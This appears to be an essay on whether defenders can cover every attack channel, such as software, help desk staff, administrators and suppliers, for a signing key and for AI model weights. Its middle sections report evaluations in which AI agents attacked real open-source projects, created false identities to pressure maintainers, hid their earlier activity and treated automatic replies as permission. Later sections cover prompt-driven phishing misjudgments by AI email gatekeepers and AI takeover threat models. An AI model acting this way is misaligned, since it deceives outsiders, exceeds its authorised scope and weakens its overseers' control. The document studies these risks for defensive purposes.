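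Among ordinary offenders, *d* may be low because crime depends heavily on convenience. According to the European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), many offenders will probably give up when fences, locks and lighting take away an easy target.

A criminal who wants money can rob another company instead, which spares this company but harms the other. A government that wants to reach this company's customers has no substitute for the signing key, so it has a strong reason to try the help desk, then an administrator, then a supplier. For such an attacker, *d* is probably close to 1, even if it is low for burglars.

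### Limits on human and AI attackers

Skill, effort and habit also keep human offenders from switching methods. Someone who can force a window may not know how to run a phone scam, and learning takes time. Skill is less of a barrier for a capable AI, since one model can look for software flaws, research employees and write to them.

Effort also matters less, because another attempt costs little. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on a hardened simulation of a company network. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research part of the network in every completed run. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, the criminal with $100,000 could pay for almost 600 runs.

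Low prices could also keep an attacker in the software channel. If breaking in through software costs $168, he has little reason to phone anyone, and the $1 million price invented earlier for attacking the signing software looks much too high. Real companies should be harder to break into, though, because the test network had no security team and an error in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also had no real users to deceive, so the test can't show which channel the models would have preferred.

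Habit is the hardest of the three to judge. A model that has practiced thousands of hacking challenges might keep trying to solve each new one with code, although some agents did not do so in July 2026.

### The incident of July 2026

AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. Each model acted as an agent, working through many steps by itself, and had the technical task of breaking into the network and retrieving a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents worked inside isolated virtual machines but had open internet access, which let them download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

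In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorized action on the live internet, a total of 19 times:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code as a proposed change, and created several false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

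The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI noticed the activity on July 28 because data was leaving one of its machines through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

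So an agent with a purely technical task moved from software to a supplier, and then to deceiving and pressuring a person, without anyone telling it to. Its fake accounts served much the same purpose as those that pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils to accept help. That case is famous and was probably in the model's training data, so the agent may not have invented the method.

The task also ended once an agent retrieved the data, but a bounded goal doesn't limit the methods an AI will use to reach it.

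This is better evidence that AI attackers look across channels than that they find the easiest one. The most serious attempts all failed. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agents to believe wrongly that no permitted solution existed, but agents in other runs behaved the same way even though they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. If those agents were good at comparing the effort each route required, they would presumably have taken the intended one.

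The 43 runs weren't independent, so the 9 in which this happened don't mean that Mythos 5 would do it a fifth of the time. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

AISI's instructions were incomplete, too. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI says it hadn't been clear before that models trained to behave well needed to be told not to deceive outsiders.

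### Whether the agent knew the people were real

An agent that believes it is deceiving characters in an exercise is less alarming than one that knows it is deceiving a person. AISI's first analysis had mixed findings. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described experiments that recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5's written reasoning often treated the people as simulated, but for invalid reasons. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

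The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers repeatedly edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate didn't fall, so simple confusion seems a poor explanation, though these experiments were themselves simulations and the model may have noticed.

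Confusion does seem to explain another case from that summer. Willison (2026) quotes an account of a test in which a fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and the model broke into the real website by mistake. That attack stayed within the software channel. The same may be true of several other incidents in 2026, in which agents left their tests and broke into real systems. An exception is a malicious software package that Mythos 5 released during one of Anthropic's own evaluations. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) also describes this package.

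Models differ greatly in how readily they do this. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models are better at recognizing a test, in which case their good behavior might not last outside one.

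### Simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI then built a test for this behavior, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The test has 100 scenarios, each run five times, in which an agent faces a hard hacking task and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, including the people on it, so nothing could reach a real target.

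Most scenarios opened with a summary of long, failed attempts. In one, the target accepts only files with a valid digital signature, which it checks before reading anything else. The agent has spent more than 19 hours on the problem and tried 2,143 variations on the signature, but it has no way to get the key. The scenario therefore tests what the agent does after the technical defense has worked.

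GPT-6 Astra often bypassed the technical defense. In a typical attack, it found that some component of the target shared its name with a real open-source project. It looked up the maintainer, wrote malicious code, opened an account under a false identity, and submitted the code to the maintainer for inclusion. Sometimes it submitted harmless changes first to build trust, as Jia Tan had done with XZ Utils.

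Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. They regard the rates as lower bounds because some agents ran out of time while still trying to open an account.

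The researchers took the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. An 8% failure rate would still be far too high for an agent working near anything valuable.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgment, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. A company that relies on its agents to ask first therefore needs a person to answer them, or at least a default answer of "no".

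The main doubt is again whether the model recognized the simulation. Astra remarked on this more in its reasoning than the older models did, which may explain part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2%. Some of its reasons for suspecting a simulation were wrong. It once called a string fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, when it had 64. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model may sometimes use such remarks to justify an attack they did not cause.

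In its own tests on realistic browsing and office tasks, however, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as getting around controls. Both results can be true, because a model can behave better in ordinary office work and still be more likely to attack a stranger after failing to solve a hacking problem for 19 hours.

### From test results to real attacks

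A test measures how often a model attacks in a situation that researchers have chosen. How often this happens in the world also depends on how common the situation is. If agents carry out *N* runs in a year, a share *q* of them put the agent in such a situation, and it attacks with probability *p* when they do, then

> Expected attacks = *N* × *q* × *p*

The simulation estimates *p* at 29.2% for one model with its filters off, but it gives no information about *q*. At that rate, 10 million runs would include about 290 attacks if one run in 10,000 were of this kind, and about three if one in a million were.

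Large collections of past runs are a better guide to the overall frequency. Anthropic searched its transcripts, including some from evaluations, for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. All four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner and mistakenly left connected to the internet. The review didn't cover AISI's incident, and it relied on Claude to recognize bad behavior by Claude. Still, it suggests that serious cases were rare in the runs it covered. Milder rule-breaking is common, at least in tests. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

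All of this concerns agents that go astray while working for someone who doesn't want them to. The company with the signing key has more to fear from an attacker who deliberately uses an AI to go after the key. The attacker chooses the situation, so *q* is 1. He will also give the agent internet access, remove whatever filters he can, and leave out the sentence about scope. AISI's results come from similar conditions, so they are a better guide to a deliberate attack than to everyday use. The attacker can even tell the agent that everyone it meets is simulated.

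Such an attacker probably can't get Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra without filters. But they can usually remove the safeguards from an open model, and AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That comparison doesn't cover how readily an open model would switch to another channel by itself, but the attacker can tell it to try the help desk.

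Nobody has good evidence on how often such attempts would succeed. One maintainer's refusal is weak evidence, because an agent that succeeds half the time is as likely as not to fail on its first try. The company should assume that a determined attacker with a capable AI will eventually try every channel within his means. The chance of losing the key then depends mainly on how well each channel resists attack.

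## Whether the scope can be widened while the goal stays bounded

According to Premise 4, a defender who takes on the missing channels can no longer have a goal he can finish. Several of the safeguards described so far are evidence against this, because they turned a human problem into a technical one. A company can finish setting up passkeys, software that refuses to reset logins over the phone, and independent rebuilds.

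None of these safeguards removes the need to trust people. They leave residual trust: the assumptions about people, suppliers or places that a safeguard still depends on.

| Safeguard | Whom the company had to trust before | Whom it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Passkeys | Every employee who might see a fake login page | The recovery desk that replaces lost keys |
| Key replacement in person, with two colleagues | Every help-desk agent | The two colleagues, and whoever can change the rule |
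| Two-person approval | Each administrator separately | The approvers, not to conspire or believe the same lie |
| Independent rebuilds | Everyone who can touch the build system | The people who review the source code |
| Tamper-responding hardware | Everyone who can reach the server | The hardware's maker, and the guards who limit an intruder's time with it |
| A key split among three sites | The guards at one site | The guards, not to fail at two sites at once |

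Trusting fewer people with a model can greatly reduce the risk of a leak. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs a research center at RAND, describes the head of an AI company who lets 50 employees copy a valuable model and is 98% sure that each is honest. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. Nevo doubts that anyone knows 50 people well enough to be even 98% sure of each.

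The same 2% chance of dishonesty gives very different results for a smaller group, or if a theft takes two people (assuming that any two dishonest people find each other):

| People with access | One dishonest person is enough | A theft takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.4% |

Only the combination of a small group and a two-person rule gets below a tolerance of 1%.

### Who can change the rules

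Somebody administers the software that requires two approvals. If one administrator can switch the rule off alone, an attacker needs to compromise only that person. The company could appoint a supervisor to watch the administrator, but then it has to trust the supervisor, and so on.

Whether this regress ends depends on what the supervisor can do. Suppose the administrator and the supervisor each have an independent 2% chance of being corrupt. If the supervisor can overrule the administrator, an attacker can use either of them, and the risk rises to about 4%. If the supervisor can only veto the administrator's actions, the attacker needs both, and the risk falls to 0.04%. Adding layers of supervision therefore increases the risk if supervisors can overrule those below them, and reduces it if they have only a veto.

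The company can also apply the approval rule to changes in the rule itself. Any two of the five administrators can approve a signature, and any change to the rule, including who the five are, also needs at least two approvals. Nobody can override the group. This doesn't help if the approvers don't know what they are approving, as at Bybit, where a change of control looked like a routine transfer. A change to the rules should therefore look different from ordinary business, need more approvals and take effect only after a delay.

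Companies usually want an override in case nobody is available to approve something urgent. If each of the five administrators is independently unavailable 5% of the time, at least two are available 99.997% of the time. The override would rarely be needed, but it would give attackers a permanent additional route.

Some residual trust always remains. If each further layer cut the risk to a tenth of its previous level, a company that started at 20% would be below 1% after two layers. No number of layers would bring the risk to zero, but a company that accepts a small risk can eventually stop adding them.

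A more serious difficulty is that one event can defeat every layer at once. If there is a 0.5% chance of such an event, no number of layers will reduce the risk below 0.5%. The company's own government could cause such an event, for example, because it has power over all five administrators. The research institute RAND (2024) warns in *Securing AI Model Weights* that its analysis understates the difficulty for organizations in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

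### RAND's finite lists

*Securing AI Model Weights* is also a serious attempt to cover every channel and still have a stopping point. Its subject is the theft of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that someone needs in order to run it. RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Besides software flaws, the list includes bribery, extortion, corrupt suppliers, armed break-ins and even military takeover. RAND then described five kinds of attacker:

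| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | State agency, standard operation | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

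(Level 3 also includes insiders, who have less money but much better access.)

Each attacker has a matching security level, a set of measures meant to stop it. A company that wants protection against criminal syndicates can adopt the broad but bounded goal of putting the measures for levels 1 to 3 in place and keeping them up to date, without trying to make theft as hard as possible.

Meeting one of RAND's security levels doesn't establish that a defense is sufficient in the sense defined earlier. The levels specify the attacker's budget *B* but leave the tolerated probability *ε* vague. A system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely thwart" the attacker, while for level 5 someone could "plausibly" claim that it does. RAND's estimates of what attackers can do also apply to single operations, but it says that leading states can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. If a defense stops 95%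 of them and ten are aimed at the same company, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

RAND's levels rest mainly on expert judgment, which is weakest for the attacks that only a wide scope covers. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers, but disagreed much more about physical attacks, suppliers, human intelligence and what states can do. RAND also assumes that some attack methods are unknown to defenders, and it doesn't present its levels as a complete standard.

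A follow-up from the same institute, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applies the approach to the ideas behind AI models, such as a better training method. It drew on 20 experts and lists 44 methods of attack, again in nine categories. Six are new, including drawing secrets out of someone in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The measures for the two highest levels show what it might take to cover people, suppliers and buildings against a state:

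| | Added at level 4 | Added at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Two people needed for the most sensitive access; monitoring of staff travel and communications; compulsory vacations; searches on leaving | Government-style security clearance; no remote work; travel restrictions; possibly living on site |
| **Suppliers** | Independent checks of the hardware supply chain; reproducible builds; no AI coding assistants run by outside companies | Different suppliers for different groups of secrets |
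| **Buildings** | Radio shielding; soundproof rooms; sensors around the perimeter | The US standard for facilities that hold top intelligence secrets |

Level 5 also calls for formally verified system software, such as seL4. The seL4 proof, which looked like a nearly perfect defense in its own domain, covers one item on a list that also includes employees' sleeping arrangements.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some of these measures may be impossible without government help, and that secure buildings and vetting programs can take years to set up. Even then, planted employees are hard to detect, and clearance doesn't fully solve the problem. They describe completely isolating insights as "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible". The experts didn't dispute that the strictest measures would be costly, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

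### Knowledge in people's heads

A perimeter works best when people can use an asset without seeing it. For example, an administrator can get signatures from a module without seeing the key, and a customer can use a model without seeing its weights.

Weights are also very large, and RAND says that those of leading models take up terabytes. Its level 4 measures include hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At a hypothetical limit of 10 kilobytes a second, copying two terabytes would take more than six years, while a page of text describing a new training method would get out in under a second.

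A researcher can leak a method without using the network, because he has to understand it in order to work on it. He still knows it when he goes home or changes jobs. He may not realize which details are secret when a friendly stranger asks about them at a conference. Participants in RAND's workshop said that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

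Their main answer is compartmentalization, where each person knows only part of the secret. Suppose 40 researchers know a complete method and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. The chance that it leaks is 55%. If the company instead splits the method into four parts and tells each part to ten people, the chance that all four parts leak is only about 0.1%. But the chance that at least one part leaks is still 55%, and a competitor may need only that part. Splitting the method also makes the work harder, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

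An idea may not have to stay secret for long, though. Some insights give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks before somebody else finds them. A defense with a short *T* has a natural end, even if it could never have held for a decade.

### AI gatekeepers

If people are the problem, a company could replace them with AI. An AI has no debts and no family that someone can threaten, and it doesn't get tired at the end of the week, but it can still be fooled.

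Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 language models as email assistants that decide whether to follow a link. Each model judged 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, under ten system prompts (standing instructions for the model). The prompt strongly affected the results. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, let through 97% of the phishing emails when its prompt described a busy boss and included an instruction not to waste time on "excessive verification", but less than 1% when its prompt included an instruction to be cautious.

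The 97% is the worst result for one model under one prompt. The averages across all 11 models were less extreme:

| Instructions | Phishing emails let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The cautious prompt would be useless in an office because it blocked most of the real mail. But a well-meaning manager might write something like the efficiency prompt.

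Litvak then wrote more precise instructions, which told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's. GPT-4o-mini now caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. An attacker can get around this check by registering a domain for about $10 a year and using it for both the sender address and the link. On 73 such emails, GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1%. Under the minimal instructions, which didn't mention domains, the 11 models caught an average of 81.2% of the same emails. The precise rule had led most of the models to ignore other warning signs.

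Another prompt let the models block an email with a matching domain if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini then caught 76.7% of these emails and blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail. The same prompt made Claude Haiku 4.5 block 67.6% of legitimate mail, so a company can't assume that instructions tested on one model will work on another.

The study is limited because an AI wrote the emails and the models couldn't look up a domain's age, verify the sender or see earlier correspondence. Litvak also left out the most expensive models, and newer ones have appeared since. The results show that an AI gatekeeper moves trust to whoever writes its instructions, but not that AI gatekeepers are worse than human ones, because no people judged the same emails.

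Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. If two human approvers each have an independent 10% chance of believing a false story, the chance that both believe it is 1%. Two copies of one model with the same instructions and file will usually agree, so if each has a 10% chance of believing the story, the chance that both do is still close to 10%. The attacker may also be able to test stories on his own copy until one works. An AI is therefore more useful as a second check alongside a person than as a replacement for both approvers. Where a fixed rule is enough, as with password resets by phone, the company doesn't need a gatekeeper that uses judgment.

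An AI with wide access can also open a new attack route. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants may reveal restricted material to employees not permitted to see it. They cite researchers' 2025 demonstration of a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code and passwords from private projects.

### Watching staff and judging loyalty

A defensive AI that took full responsibility for people would have to watch what they do, judge whether they are loyal, and counter anyone who tries to win them over. Only some of these tasks can ever be finished.

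Watching what people do can be a bounded task. For example, an AI that checks each day's signatures against the release plan has nothing more to check until the next day.

Loyalty is much harder because no test can establish it. Suppose an administrator has a 2% chance of being disloyal, loyal people always pass a test, and disloyal people pass it 90% of the time. If he passes ten independent tests, the chance that he is disloyal falls to 0.7%. If disloyal people are careful enough to pass each test 99% of the time, it falls only to 1.8%. The tests are therefore least effective against careful disloyal people, who are the ones who matter most. Someone who is loyal when tested may also accept a bribe a month later.

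Countering persuasion has no clear end point either. The AI would need to know what employees hear, including at home, and argue against it. The attacker could always try again, and success would mean that employees believed what the AI told them. A company that owned such a system could also use it to talk employees out of joining a union.

The loss of privacy starts well before that. RAND's level 4 measures include analyzing the content of employees' communications and requiring some employees to disclose personal relationships. The law may forbid parts of this. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI used to detect disloyalty may also flag employees who are about to report wrongdoing, although RAND's measures include protection for whistleblowers.

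Such a system would also give great power to whoever controls it. Its files would be worth stealing, because a list of employees with debts, grievances or secret relationships would help an attacker choose whom to bribe.

A company can avoid most of this by limiting what any one person can do instead of trying to find out what they think. Two-person approval works the same way whether an administrator is bribed, threatened or convinced.

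### Defenders who have to obey the law

Some writers argue that even a defender with a wide remit is at a disadvantage, because it has to obey the law. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) considers whether AI systems that do what their owners intend could stop another AI from seizing power. The defensive AI is constrained because its owners are legally responsible for it, while the attacking AI can spread to hacked servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people into helping it.

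The paper compares the legal forms that a defensive AI could take. A private security company may have few legal options outside its clients' systems. A police force has wider powers, but it can act only within its territory and after someone breaks the law. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but risks starting a war. If an AI could take power by lawful persuasion alone, the police would have no grounds to stop it.

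otto.barten and Martin accept that defenders have advantages too, such as lawful access to money, staff and the help of the authorities, and they conclude that the overall balance is uncertain. Governments could give defensive AI more freedom, but they point out that this could create dangers of its own.

The asymmetry matters less for the signing key than for a struggle over world power. The company owns the module and can legally decide who may approve a signature and refuse any request. The law also works against the attacker's helpers, such as the man who tried to bribe a Tesla employee. But the company is at a disadvantage in pursuing an attacker abroad or finding out whom he is talking to.

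otto.barten and Martin also argue that layers of defense don't help if victory in a single domain is enough for the attacker to win outright. This is premise 2 on a larger scale. It shows that every such domain needs a defense, but not that one defender has to provide them all.

### Proofs that allow for people

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose relying on mathematical proof instead of trying to outwit a powerful AI, because no AI, however capable, could do something mathematically impossible. Hardware would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met requirements set by people. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could let an untrusted AI write the proofs and trust only a small checker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a broader family of proposals that each have three parts: a model of the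 world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that a proof is about a model, not the world itself. He argues that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complicated to model accurately, such as human bodies and societies, and that nobody can measure their starting state well enough. Guarantees about physical machines would also require people to keep inspecting the machines.

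Dickson's objection is convincing against any proof that has to predict what people will do. But a proof can sometimes allow for people without predicting them, by assuming that they may do anything. For a signing system with two-person approval, the theorem could be:

> For every administrator and every sequence of actions he can take alone, the system signs nothing.

This would hold even if a brilliant AI had talked the administrator into helping, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about his psychology. It does depend on the hardware behaving as modeled, and it doesn't cover two administrators who conspire or believe the same lie. No proof can establish how likely that is, because it depends on the people involved.

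### Sharing the work

Supporters of narrow AI defenders can reply that one system never had to cover every channel. Companies already have people who vet staff, guard buildings and check suppliers, and the AI could be one part of that arrangement. Suppose the company gives each team its own limit *ε*ᵢ on the chance of a loss through its channel, and let *ε*₀ be the chance of a loss through routes that nobody has listed. Then

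> Pr(loss) ≤ *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₙ + *ε*₀

This holds whether or not the routes are independent. A company with a tolerance of 1% could allow 0.1% for software, 0.2% for the help desk, 0.3% for administrators, 0.2% for suppliers and 0.1% for the building, which leaves 0.1% for everything else. An AI that looks for software flaws could then stop at 0.1%. Together, the teams would cover every known channel, and each would have a goal it could reach. So premise 4 is, in principle, false.

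Someone has to make sure that the limits add up and that no route is left uncovered between two teams, as caller verification seems to have been at Clorox. Each limit also has to allow for attackers switching routes. The help desk needs to stay within 0.2% even when attackers who have given up on the software start calling it, not just at the current rate of calls.

The limits are also hard to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds would take about 3,000 independent test attacks, all of them failing. A company could run that many automated attacks on its software, but staging 3,000 attempts to bribe five administrators would be impractical.

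No test can measure *ε*₀ directly, because it concerns routes that nobody has thought of. Testers who are free to choose their own route can at least find some of them. RAND's level 3 measures include hiring an elite outside team, giving it access to the system's design, and having it test insider threats as well as software.

### Recovery after a loss

A company that can't make theft unlikely enough may still be able to undo the damage. If a theft happens with probability *p* and the company recovers in time in a share *r* of cases, then

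> Pr(lasting loss) = *p* × (1 − *r*)

If the chance of theft is 5% and recovery succeeds in 90% of cases, the chance of a lasting loss is 0.5%. The company therefore meets a tolerance of 1%, which it would not have met through prevention alone.

To recover from the theft of a signing key, a company has to notice the theft, revoke the key and get customers' machines to accept a new one. It can prepare by building revocation into its software and practicing the switch. It still has to detect the theft quickly, and detection can take minutes, as at TanStack, or months, as at SolarWinds. Revoking the key also doesn't remove malicious software that customers have already installed.

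Recovery doesn't work for copied weights because the company can't recall the copies. The original stays where it was, so nothing appears to be missing. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Nevo explained to Rodriguez and Harris that a thief who runs his own copy escapes the company's monitoring and can train away the model's safeguards. In 2024, he said that running a large model usually costs less than half a cent for several hundred words. A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but if it can help someone do something terrible, it still can after the company releases a successor.

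Suppose a company tolerates a 1% chance of a theft it can't recover from. If it recovers from 90% of key thefts, it can accept a 10% chance that someone steals its signing key. It can recover from almost none of the thefts of its model weights, so it has to keep the chance of such a theft to about 1%.
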